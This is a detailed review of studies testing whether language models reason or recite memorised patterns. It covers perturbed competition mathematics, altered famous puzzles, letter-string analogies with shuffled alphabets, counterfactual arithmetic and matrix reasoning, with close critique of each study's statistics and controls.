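Huang and colleagues gave the model this problem 20 times. It answered correctly in half of the attempts, and they attribute 30% of its mistakes, or about three attempts, to the old pattern of reasoning. The published reply therefore shows a possible failure but not the model's usual behaviour.

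The example satisfies the rule that the old method must fail only if the rule is read loosely, because a solver can keep the whole original solution and add one step. Three people sit together with probability 1/12. The middle one is equally likely to speak first, second or third, so the new answer is 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36.

### Scores on both variants

Huang and colleagues tested 18 models without access to tools, because a short program that tries every case can solve many of the problems. The table shows six of the models and how many percentage points each one dropped on the hard variants, measured against two baselines.

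| Model | Seeds | Simple | Hard | Drop from seeds | Drop from simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 15.8 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 14.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 27.6 | 22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 25.8 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 26.5 | 21.5 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% | 15.4 | 1.8 |

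The paper's abstract gives drops of 16.49 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, measured from the simple variants. The performance gap defined earlier is measured from the seeds and would be 15.8 and 14.3 points.

The simple variants are a good baseline because any edit replaces a problem that the model may have seen in training with one that it probably has not, and scores on the simple variants already reflect that change. The effect can be large. MetaMath-13B, a small open model trained for mathematics, solved 32.3% of the seeds from the training part of MATH and 5.2% of those from the test part, but between 7% and 8% of the simple variants of either. Most of its 15-point drop therefore comes from replacing familiar problems, and very little from the change of method.

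The stronger models show no such pattern. o1-mini's accuracy fell from 93.9% on seed problems from the training part to 79.3% on their hard variants, and from 94.8% to 77.4% for the test part. If it had simply memorised the training problems, one would expect a larger drop for the training part than for the test part. The comparison is not decisive, because the test problems are public too and may have been in the model's training data.

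Chance can't plausibly explain these drops, though it could explain many of the drops with new names and numbers. With 279 problems and an accuracy of 78.5%, the usual margin of error is about 5 points, well below o1-mini's drop of 16.5 points.

### What went wrong in the failures

To find out why models failed, Huang and colleagues looked at hard variants that a model got wrong even though it had solved the seed or the simple variant. These accounted for 56 of o1-mini's 60 errors. Across all models, many of the failures were ordinary mistakes, such as calculation slips, missed cases and unjustified claims. In others, the model assumed that a changed condition still held, or used the seed's technique without checking that it still applied. Huang and colleagues call this a new form of memorisation, in which the model memorises a technique rather than a text.

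They inspected 20 errors by hand and estimated that this kind of memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. If they read 20 errors for each model, those percentages represent eight and five errors, with 95% confidence intervals of about 22% to 61% and 11% to 47%. The sample is far too small to show that o1-mini is more prone to the problem. It also only weakly supports their prediction that memorisation will become the next bottleneck as models improve.

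If the 20 errors were typical of o1-mini's 56, then using the familiar method where it no longer works would explain 40% of the 56, or about 22 problems. That would be roughly 8 points of accuracy, about half of the drop, but the confidence interval runs from 4 to 12 points.

Deciding that an error comes from habit is also a matter of judgement. One seed asks for all integers n such that

⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2

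where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and the only solution is 5. The hard variant replaces 4 and 2 with 9 and 3, and asks for the smallest such n. The new equation has two solutions, 10 and 13, so the answer is 10. o1-mini found both solutions and gave both as its answer, and it did so in a quarter of 20 attempts. Huang and colleagues think that it had memorised what the seed asked for. It could also have lost sight of the word "smallest" during a long calculation. Mathematical difficulty is a poor explanation, though, since the model had already solved the new equation.

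A more mechanical measure is the number of wrong answers that match the seed's answer. On the hard variants, these made up 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors, 10 of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's 61, and under 10% of errors for all but one of the other models. The count misses some cases where a model reused the old method out of habit, because that method often gives a different wrong answer when applied to the new numbers. A model repeated its whole reply to the seed word for word only once, so direct recitation was not a major cause of errors.

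### Does the original solution help or mislead?

Huang and colleagues also put the seed problem and its worked solution in the prompt, to see whether models would copy a method that no longer fitted. On the simple variants, this helped nearly every model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 58.4% to 83.2%. On the hard variants, its accuracy rose from 38.7% to 49.5%. It solved 57 hard problems that it had previously got wrong, but failed 27 that it had previously solved.

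When shown the solution, o1-mini solved 24 hard problems it had missed before but failed 24 it had previously solved, so its accuracy stayed at 78.5%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model learns something useful from the solution but can also be misled by it.

These counts exaggerate the misleading effect, because a model's answers change from one attempt to the next even when the prompt doesn't. Suppose that o1-mini had a 50% chance of solving each of 96 hard variants and always gave the same result on the rest. Two runs with identical prompts would then differ by about

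96 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 24

problems in each direction. That is an extreme assumption, but both of the problems that Huang and colleagues repeated 20 times did have mixed results. To measure the misleading effect, they would need to compare the 24 losses with the losses in a second run without the solution.

The comparison with an unrelated example is more informative. When shown a random problem and solution from the same branch of mathematics, o1-mini solved 76.0% of the hard variants and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 40.9%, both lower than with the original problem and solution. The original was the better example for 14 of the 15 models. It may still mislead a model on particular problems, but on average it helped more than it hurt.

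*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar result with much easier problems. Its benchmark, RoR-Bench, consists of elementary-school problems with small changes to their conditions. Models did better on an altered problem when shown the original problem and its solution, or when shown other altered problems. But even with this help, they scored more than 30% lower than on the original problems.

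### Harder, or only unfamiliar?

The instructions asked annotators for hard variants that need more difficult skills, and raising the degree of a polynomial makes a problem harder for anyone. A drop in accuracy could therefore come from the added difficulty, from models using a familiar method where it no longer works, or from both. Huang and colleagues describe the drop as a sign of difficulty in one place and as a sign of bias towards familiar patterns of reasoning in another.

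Difficulty alone can produce drops of this size. *RIDE* (2025) rewrites competition problems to make them harder, using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult test items are from solvers' results. The models it tested lost an average of 21.7% of their original accuracy, and even GPT-5 lost some. In MATH-Perturb, o1-mini's accuracy was about 17% lower on the hard variants than on the simple ones. The two figures are not directly comparable because the problems and models differ, but a 17% loss alone doesn't show that a model applied the familiar method out of habit.

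The annotators' judgement of difficulty also doesn't always match which problems a model fails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 20 hard variants despite failing both the corresponding seed problems and simple variants. Some of these results may be luck, but Huang and colleagues attribute them to a mismatch between the models' abilities and the annotators' expectations.

The content of the wrong answers can help to separate habit from difficulty. If g is the method that solves the seed and h is the hard variant, a tester can work out in advance what g would give for h, and then calculate

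trap rate = answers equal to g(h) / all answers

The trap answer to the round-table problem is 1/12. If models err out of habit, they should often give this answer, whereas errors caused by difficulty should be spread over many wrong answers.

*MedEinst* (2026) uses a measure of this kind for medical diagnosis. It is named after the Einstellung effect, which in psychology means sticking to a familiar solution when it no longer fits. The cases resemble a familiar illness but contain subtle evidence against it. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly gave the familiar diagnosis at a rate of 60.9%, much more often than some less capable models, possibly because a model has to know the familiar diagnosis to fall back on it. Model size had no meaningful relation to robustness.

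In mathematics, even a high trap rate doesn't show whether solvers repeated the familiar method or found the variant too difficult. The trap answer is often what a solver gets by leaving out the last step of the correct solution. For example, a solver who finds the round-table variant too difficult and never notices that the order of speakers matters will also answer 1/12.

A stronger control would keep the hard problem and remove its resemblance to the seed. For example, ten lamps stand in a ring, and three different lamps chosen at random light up one after another. What is the probability that each lamp after the first is next to the one before it? The answer is again 1/36, by the same calculation. If difficulty explains the failures, models should do no better with lamps than with speakers. If the round table leads models to use the familiar method, they should do better with lamps.

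Disguising a problem may itself lower performance. *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning* (Beyer and Reed, 2025) reports a drastic drop in performance on obfuscated versions of well-known puzzles. An improvement on the lamps would therefore be more convincing, since it would have occurred despite the disguise. A lack of improvement would be harder to interpret, and the tester would need to disguise some seeds as well to measure the disguise's effect.

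Huang and colleagues did not include human solvers, who would provide another control. One group could solve the hard variants without seeing the seeds, to show how difficult the variants are. A second group could solve the seeds first, and if it did worse than the first group, the difference would show how much a newly formed habit interferes with human reasoning. Letting the models write programs would also help, as it did with the arithmetic templates. A program can count all 720 orders of speakers without error, so a model that still answered 1/12 must have given the program the wrong condition.

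Another way to separate difficulty from habit is to use altered problems that are easy. According to *Recitation over Reasoning*, changing one phrase in elementary problems could reduce the performance of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 by 60%. A single changed phrase seems unlikely to make schoolwork that hard for models of their ability, so habit is a better explanation here than in MATH-Perturb, provided the altered questions are clear.

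### Famous puzzles with trivial answers

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) go furthest in this direction in *PHANTOM RECALL*. They altered 25 logic puzzles, most of them well known, by hand to make 149 variants, often aiming to make the question as trivial as possible. In one variant of a puzzle about measuring out 4 litres with jugs, a jug already contains exactly 4 litres, so the solver need not pour anything. They call it phantom recall when a model confidently gives the stock solution to a puzzle that has changed.

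They tested 11 models and describe accuracy on the unaltered puzzles as near-perfect. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate at 59.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 54.4%. GPT-4o scored 29.5%. The five open models ranged from 22.1% for Mistral 7B to 49.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Surprisingly for such a small model, Qwen did better than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

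If the variants are trivial, difficulty cannot explain these scores, but some variants are also unclear. In the classic version of one puzzle, an ant on each corner of a triangle picks a direction at random. The ants avoid a collision only if they all go the same way, which happens in two of the 2³ = 8 combinations of directions, so the probability of a collision is 6/8 = 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction". The official answer is zero, because ants that all walk clockwise never meet head-on.

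The models answered 3/4. One explained that it took the phrase to mean "randomly pick a direction", which is a reasonable reading of an odd sentence. The supposedly irrelevant clauses in arithmetic questions were also open to more than one reading.

A second example is better evidence of phantom recall. A condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of armed killers, and a room of lions that have not eaten for three years. The usual answer is the lions, which must have starved to death. The variant changes three years to three days and describes the first room as "full of fireplace of raging fires". Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all still chose the lions and said the animals would be dead or too weak to be dangerous. That is false after three days, and the claim most likely comes from the original puzzle. The official answer is that the first room is safe because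 the fire is in a fireplace, but this depends on a strangely worded phrase. The models' explanations are therefore stronger evidence of phantom recall than their failure to match the official answer.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say that phantom recall and over-elaborate answers dominate the errors, but their error classification has no category for either. It sorts the steps of an argument by whether the premise and the conclusion are sound. A tester could measure phantom recall directly by counting how many wrong answers match the original puzzle's solution, as Huang and colleagues did for mathematics.

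The comparison with people is also weaker than it appears. The abstract states that models do significantly worse than people on the variants, but the paper reports no score for people solving them. Its "human accuracy" figures come from three people who graded the models' answers. Without results from human solvers, it is hard to know how many of the 149 variants have an answer that most people would accept.

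Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to read each puzzle twice, check their work, and avoid both memorised solutions and "standard" interpretations. The open models' accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 points. Some of the errors were therefore avoidable, but the prompt combined too many instructions to show whether the models had been relying on memory or misreading the puzzles.

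### Results for newer models

Most published scores on these benchmarks are for models from 2025 or earlier. Wizwand's *Mathematical Problem Solving on MATH-Perturb MP-hard*, a web page that collects results on the hard variants, lists open models, with entries from February 2026. The best of them, a version of DeepMath, scores 56.3%, well below o1-mini's score a year earlier. The list includes none of the leading commercial models of 2026, so it provides little evidence of how well the best current models perform.

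The original MATH problems have become too easy to distinguish the best models. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 96.4% on a selection of them, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have levelled off near the top. It is unknown whether the hard variants have also become too easy. The newest models' success on the impossible mechanics problems suggests they may have, since those problems also contain a small edit that makes the usual calculation inappropriate.

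## Letter-string analogies with changed alphabets

If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to? Most people answer ijl, because the last letter of abc moves one place along the alphabet. A tester can keep this relation and change the alphabet, so that "the next letter" is still clearly defined but is a different letter. Between 2022 and 2024, three groups of researchers used such variants to argue about whether language models can reason by analogy.

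### From Copycat to GPT-3

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string analogies in the 1980s as a tiny world for studying how people make analogies, and he and Melanie Mitchell later modelled the process in a computer program called Copycat. In terms of Gentner's structure mapping, the solver keeps the relation between neighbouring letters and ignores which letters they are. Hofstadter and Mitchell excluded arithmetic so that no problem would depend on facts such as t coming eleven letters after i.

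The problems have no single correct answer. Someone could answer ijd, because "replace the last letter with d" also turns abc into abd. But most people prefer the more abstract rule, and researchers usually count only the answer it gives as correct.

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave a large set of these problems to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The problems use six transformations: adding the next letter, replacing the last letter with the one after it in the alphabet, replacing the first letter with the one before it, removing a repeated letter, correcting a wrong letter, and sorting. In the simplest problems, the target differs from the example only in its letters. Harder problems have one to three further differences, which the researchers call generalisations. For example, the target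 may have doubled letters (iijjkkll), run backwards (lkji) or consist of numbers.

GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students' odds. If the students had got half the problems right, GPT-3 would have got about 64% right. Its advantage came mainly from the problems without generalisations. The types of problem that were hard for the students also tended to be hard for GPT-3, with a correlation of 0.70.

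GPT-3 also did better than students on digit matrices. These are three-by-three grids of digits with the last entry missing, modelled on a well-known intelligence test. Webb and colleagues concluded that the model had an emergent ability to reason by analogy "zero-shot", meaning without special training or solved examples. They had invented the digit matrices for the study, so GPT-3 could not have learned from copies of them, but letter-string problems had been on the web for years.

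### Tasks with one rule replaced

At about the same time, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, proposed a general way to find out whether a model's skill depends on familiar conditions. They treat a task as a function f that turns an input x into an answer y under conditions w:

y = f(x, w)

A counterfactual task changes w, the assumptions behind the task, instead of x, the input that most tests change. For example, it might switch from ordinary arithmetic to base 9. The procedure stays the same, but the carry happens at nine instead of ten. To add 25 and 37 in base 9, the solver adds 5 and 7 to get twelve, which is one nine and three, then writes 3 and carries 1. Then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 63. A solver who slips back into ordinary arithmetic will answer 62.

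Wu and colleagues built 11 such tasks. In one, the model works with an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. In others, it judges chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, or finds chords on a guitar with altered tuning. The four models they tested, including GPT-4, beat chance on most of the changed tasks but did consistently and substantially worse than on the usual versions. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have some general ability but also rely on procedures that work only under the usual conditions.

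That conclusion requires ruling out two other explanations. The model may simply not have taken in the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore add a comprehension check, a much easier task g with an input z whose answer depends on the conditions:

g(z, new conditions) ≠ g(z, usual conditions)

For base 9, the researchers ask which number comes next, so the answer after 18 is 20, not 19. A model that passes is at least using the new base. But the researchers choose these checks by intuition, and a check may not cover everything the full task requires.

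The changed task may also be harder in itself, as the hard edits of competition problems were. To check this, the critics of the GPT-3 study gave both versions to people.

### A shuffled alphabet and a longer step

Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, a commentary that first appeared in 2023, put the whole alphabet in a random order:

xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

The solver sees this alphabet along with each problem. Suppose that bfzt changes to bfzn, and the target is pdic.

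1. In the example, the first three letters stay the same and t becomes n.
2. In the stated alphabet, n comes directly after t, so the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one.
3. The last letter of the target is c, and the stated alphabet has s after c. The answer is pdis.

A solver who finds the rule but looks up c in the usual alphabet will answer pdid. Copying the n from the example gives pdin. A solver who used only the usual alphabet would not find the rule, because n comes before t in that order.

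Hodel and West also lengthened the step from one letter to two. In the shuffled alphabet, for example, xylk becomes xylkb, skipping w, so tnjr should become tnjra. They gave the problems to GPT-3 and to 121 students at the University of Washington. The students did about as well on the changed problems as on the originals. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six transformations. It did well only at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, neither of which requires adding a letter that isn't in the string.

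This result combines two changes, the new alphabet and the longer step. The new alphabet was not the only problem, because GPT-3's accuracy also fell significantly when the longer step was used with the usual alphabet, on every transformation except removing a repeated letter.

Their comprehension check was also weak. They gave GPT-3 the shuffled alphabet with one-letter steps and accepted a score of at least 30% of its original accuracy as evidence that it could process the alphabet.

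Hodel and West point out that a model's rank against people doesn't settle whether it can reason by analogy, just as nobody concludes that children lack the ability because adults outscore them on an analogy test. They use the students' results only to confirm that the changed problems are fair. The results show that the changes didn't make the problems much harder for people, but a change that is easy for people can still be difficult for a model for reasons unrelated to analogy.

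### Permuted letters and symbols

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) varied how much of the alphabet changed and kept the original one-letter steps. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, making seven alphabets for each number, and also made alphabets of non-letter symbols. They recruited 263 people online to solve 14 problems each and gave the same kinds of problem to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

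The smallest changes to the alphabet leave most answers the same. In the example prompt's alphabet, b and u have swapped places. If the last letter moves forward one step, qrst becomes qrsb in this alphabet and qrsu in the usual one, but ijkl becomes ijkm in both. Only 2 of the 22 possible four-letter targets have different answers, so a tester who wants to catch reliance on the usual alphabet has to pick targets near the moved letters.

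The table shows accuracy over all alphabets, including the usual one, by number of generalisations.

| Solver | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 75.4% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% | 33.3% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 19.5% |

Some of the averages cover different mixes of problems. GPT-3 appears to come close to the human score on problems with one generalisation, but it was not tested on the ones that use symbols. Those accounted for more than a quarter of the human answers, and people did badly on them. Symbol problems with two or three generalisations were not tested.

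On the simplest problems, human accuracy stayed roughly constant across alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell when the alphabet changed, most of all with symbols. The pattern was weaker on problems with one or two generalisations. With three, people and models did poorly whatever the alphabet, so those problems are of little use for measuring robustness.

Lewis and Mitchell's participants, unlike the models, worked through one sample problem first. This probably doesn't explain the difference, because the models did worse when Lewis and Mitchell gave them a prompt with a solved example, similar to the instructions for people. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024), a smaller study, compared several models with adults and children. According to Lewis and Mitchell, the models again did poorly on the variants compared with people.

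Lewis and Mitchell checked comprehension by asking the models which letter comes before or after a given one. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly in both permuted and symbol alphabets, and named the previous letter correctly at least 97% of the time. The older models had more trouble when a letter or its neighbour had moved. GPT-3 gave the right next letter in 82% of these cases, and GPT-3.5 gave the right previous letter in 75%.

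They also examined samples of the wrong answers. About 39% of the human errors followed a valid alternative rule, like the answer ijd above, compared with 22% for GPT-4 and 6% for GPT-3. This suggests that the scoring was harsher on people than on models. If the samples were typical of the simplest problems, counting these answers as correct would raise the human score from about 75% to 85% and GPT-4's from 45% to 57%, so the gap would barely change. GPT-3 and GPT-4 also made some errors by using the usual alphabet instead of the stated one, which few people did.

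### Can GPT-4 make the analogy but not count?

Webb and colleagues replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argue that a solver must convert letters into positions in the new alphabet, which requires counting, and that language models are known to count badly. Counting would then be an auxiliary demand, a skill the test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists try to remove such demands when they test young children or animals, and Webb and colleagues want them removed from tests of models too.

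To test this explanation, they gave the problems with Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. Without being told to, it usually wrote code that looked up each letter's position. In one problem, qahv becomes qahm, and kwbf must be changed in the same way. The program found v at position 15 and m at position 17, counting from 0. GPT-4 concluded that the last letter moves forward two places, and answered kwbt.

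This version got 40 of 60 problems right with a step of one letter and 30 of 60 with a step of two. Its accuracy was not significantly different from that of 196 people recruited online, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse than those people. With only 120 answers, the margin of error for its overall score of 58% is about 9 points either way, so we can only say that its accuracy was roughly human. The researchers also made up a second shuffled alphabet, which gave nearly identical results, so the model was not recalling published answers.

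However, the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than the ability to count. Webb and colleagues told the ordinary version to give only the answer, while the version with code typically wrote out a long chain of reasoning first. Some of the improvement may have come from this written reasoning. A third condition, with written reasoning but no code, would have shown how much.

Their best evidence for the counting explanation comes from problems that involved extending a sequence with a two-letter step. The model got 9 of 10 wrong. In those nine, it assumed a step of one instead of using code to measure it. It used code on the tenth and got it right.

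Code helped much less with other transformations. The model failed all 20 problems that required repairing a sequence, although 16 of its answers followed a valid alternative rule. Such answers were also common in sorting problems. If xklyw becomes xylkw, the intended rule is to put the letters in the order of the changed alphabet, so hrqaj should become jrqah. But swapping the second and fourth letters also fits the example and gives haqrj. Overall, 46% of the model's errors followed a valid alternative rule. Webb and colleagues compare this with the 39% that Lewis and Mitchell found for human errors.

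In their later paper, Lewis and Mitchell answer that a person can see that s comes after c in a changed alphabet without knowing that c is the 24th letter. They regard understanding "next" in an unfamiliar alphabet as part of the ability they set out to test. They also point out that the domain's inventors had excluded arithmetic, so converting letters into numbers goes against its spirit.

The comprehension checks give some idea of how far difficulty with the alphabet could explain the results. Suppose that a problem requires three look-ups and that errors are independent. A model that gets 82% of look-ups right, as GPT-3 did for the next letter, would get all three right with a probability of

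0.82³ ≈ 0.55

So GPT-3 could have lost a lot of accuracy on some permuted alphabets even while reasoning well by analogy. For GPT-4, the figure is 0.97³ ≈ 0.91 at its lowest rate of 97%, and GPT-4 made no errors in finding the next letter. Trouble finding neighbouring letters is therefore a poor explanation for GPT-4's failures on Lewis and Mitchell's one-letter steps. It is a more plausible explanation for Hodel and West's two-letter steps, which no comparable check covered.

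Each part of the task might still have been easy for GPT-4 and the combination hard, especially as it had to answer without written working. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, attributes the same results to a problem with retrieving, abstracting or re-describing the relevant relations, all of which are parts of making an analogy. These experiments can't show which of these steps failed.

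### Moving the blank and rewording the story

Lewis and Mitchell also changed the digit matrices. A simple matrix has the rows 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 blank, so the missing number is 6. In one variant they moved the blank to a random position, and in another they replaced the digits with symbols.

| Solver | Original digits | Blank moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
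| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Moving the blank lowered both models' scores by about 33 points but did not lower people's. GPT-4 could parse the format, since it correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a simple matrix (GPT-3.5 did so in six). The models' scores may have dropped because a language model can solve the matrix by continuing the text when the blank comes last.

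Symbols made little difference in the matrix problems, although they had been the hardest alphabets for the models in the letter problems. This makes sense because letter problems depend on the order of the symbols, while these matrices only require telling them apart. Lewis and Mitchell left out the matrices in which numbers rise or fall, since symbols have no natural order. Those matrices are among the harder ones, so leaving them out may have raised the average for symbols enough to hide a small drop in accuracy.

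The third domain was stories. In one, a mule thinks some pears look rotten and wants to find out whether he is right, but he cannot reach them and is disappointed. The solver has to choose the better match from two stories about a girl in a record shop. In the correct one, she suspects that some records are bad and wants to buy them to check, but she can't afford them. The other story has similar events but different causes. She wants the records, can't afford them, and then decides that they are probably boring.

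GPT-4 chose correctly for all 18 stories when the right answer came first and for 13 when it came second. People scored 78% in either order. If order had no effect, five changes would all go in the same direction about one time in 16, so this is modest evidence that order matters to GPT-4, though Webb and colleagues' own data show the same tendency. GPT-4 averaged 86% over both orders, which is still better than people did.

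Lewis and Mitchell then reworded the correct stories, because many had matched the original story sentence by sentence. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%, so both had apparently benefited from the superficial match. Eighteen stories are too few to tell whether GPT-4's accuracy really fell more than people's.

### Longer matrices for reasoning models

Lewis and Mitchell tested models that answered immediately. They left reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, for later research. In *I-RAVEN-X*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) compare both types on matrices related to the digit matrices. Each entry is a list of numbers that stand for features such as an object's size and colour. Each feature follows its own rule along the row, and the model picks the missing entry from eight candidates.

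I-RAVEN-X makes the rows ten entries long instead of three and allows up to 1,000 values for a feature instead of 10. Under an addition rule, the last entry in a row is the sum of the other two in the original matrices and of the other nine in I-RAVEN-X. The table gives accuracy on whole problems and on the features with an addition or subtraction rule.

| Model | Original: whole problem | Original: arithmetic | I-RAVEN-X: whole problem | I-RAVEN-X: arithmetic |
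|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 85.0% | 45.0% | 74.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 93.2% | 73.6% | 76.6% | 8.4% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 92.6% | 86.1% | 80.6% | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.6% | 74.8% | 82.8% | 65.8% |

On average, arithmetic accuracy fell from 59.3% to 4.4% for the first two models and from 80.5% to 63.0% for the two reasoning models. Most of this drop does not show up in the scores on whole problems, because many problems contain no arithmetic rule.

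The objection about counting applies here too. Llama-3 and GPT-4 gave answers of about 21 word pieces, so they had to add nine numbers without writing out the steps, and they might have failed even if they had found the rule. The reasoning models wrote thousands of word pieces per problem. Their accuracy fell mostly because the rows were longer, since increasing the range of values from 100 to 1,000 had little consistent effect.

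Camposampiero and colleagues also made the entries uncertain, to imitate imperfect vision. They added up to ten irrelevant features with random values and replaced exact values with probabilities (for example, a 53% chance of 917 and smaller chances of 916 and 918). Either change alone lowered accuracy on whole problems by at most about 11 points for o3-mini and about 20 for R1. Together, they lowered it from 81.0% to 17.0% for o3-mini and from 82.8% to 23.2% for R1, while guessing would give 12.5%.

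Camposampiero and colleagues suggest that the models may be unable to reason about several uncertain values at once, or that the longer prompts may have confused them. Arithmetic was not the main cause, because accuracy on the arithmetic features stayed above 40%. o3-mini may also have scored lower because it ran out of space. It wrote about 18,500 tokens per problem on average, with a limit of 25,000, and the researchers recorded a missing answer as a choice of the first candidate. They report no human scores for either version, so it is unclear how hard the combination would be for a person with pen and paper.

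### Arithmetic with changed rules

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) returns to counterfactual arithmetic and separates finding a rule from applying it. It takes short calculations from GSM8K, the collection of school problems behind GSM-Symbolic, and applies one of nine rules. One rule reverses the digits of every number, including the result, so 123 + 10 becomes 321 + 01 = 322, which is reversed to give 223 instead of the usual 133. A program generates new problems from a random seed, so memorising a published copy of the test soon stops helping. The study used five sets of 405 problems.

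In one condition the model gets only solved examples and has to infer the rule. In the other it also gets a description of the rule.

| Model | 8 examples | 512 examples | Rule only | Rule and 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.3% | 87.2% | 83.7% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.4% | 65.2% | 83.5% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.3% | 47.2% | 71.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 40.8% | 51.1% | 81.7% | 81.8% |

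With 512 examples, a description of the rule raised Qwen's accuracy by about 31 points and GPT-5's by only 9. Much of Qwen's difficulty was therefore in finding the rule.

A model that ignored the new rules would still get about 20% of the answers right, because some problems have the same answer under the old and new rules. If the rule is to swap the digits 1 and 2, then 123 + 10 becomes 213 + 20 = 233, and swapping back gives 133, the ordinary answer. Rotating the digits of 52 by two places also changes nothing. A tester should report such problems separately, as with the alphabet in which b and u swap places.

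The descriptions may also be easy to misunderstand. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate a rule that swaps 1 and 7 with the example 10 × 3 = 210. Their definition also applies the swap to the result, which would make it 270. This may be a slip in one illustration, but if the test problems had the same inconsistency, models that followed the definition would lose marks.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5 72B's errors changed with more examples. At first it mostly gave the ordinary answer. Later it did this less often and more often tried the new rule but got it wrong. For swapping or reversing digits, however, it still often gave the ordinary answer after 512 examples.

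Training did not produce a general skill at finding rules. The researchers trained a smaller Qwen model on eight of the nine rules and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy rose by 31.3 points when the left-out rule was reversing the sign of the result, but barely changed or fell for most of the others, including a drop of 25.5 points for swapping digits.

They tested no people, partly because nobody can reasonably read hundreds of worked examples. But people could easily try the version that states the rule, since it needs no examples.

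### Letter strings in 2026

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests two small open models, from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, on letter strings in the usual alphabet. Given two solved examples, both models largely solved problems like abc to abd. Problems that move the first letter back, as in bcd to acd, were harder. Gemma got the unchanged last letter right every time but the new first letter only 23.6% of the time. GPT-3.5 had a similar weakness in Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension checks, where it named the next letter more reliably than the previous one.

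No published study seems to have tested the leading models of 2026 on changed alphabets. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) still relies on Lewis and Mitchell's 2024 results for how language models handle letter strings. GPT-5's scores with changed arithmetic suggest that newer models would do much better than GPT-4, especially if they can reason in writing before they answer.

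## Tests at increasing distance from known training examples

A shuffled alphabet is almost certainly new to a language model, but when the training data is secret, outsiders can't tell how far the alphabet is from the closest training example.

Some researchers get around this by doing the training themselves. They choose the training examples, then build test items that share less and less with them. The less a test item shares with the example the system learned from, the greater its transfer distance. Early studies trained small networks from scratch, so the researchers knew everything the networks had learned from. Recent studies usually train an existing language model further, because a network trained from scratch could not learn to program from a few dozen problems. The researchers then know how far a test item is from the extra examples, but not how far it is from the model's earlier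 training data.

### Known words in new combinations

An early test of this kind is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). A network must turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. In one version, the training data contain "jump" only as a command on its own, and the test uses it in the kinds of longer commands that the network has learned to follow with "walk" and "run". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), networks were almost perfect when the test commands were a random sample, but did very poorly on this version.

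COGS, by Kim and Linzen (2020), tests whether a network can translate English sentences into logical notation when the sentences combine words in ways held out of training. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, examine two of its tests. In the first, which they call GenPROPER, some names appear in training only on their own, and the test uses them as subjects and objects. In the second, phrases such as "beside the table" describe only objects in training ("Emma ate the cake beside the table"), and the test attaches them to subjects ("The cake beside the table burned"). A small network trained from scratch got 98% of the first test right and none of the second.

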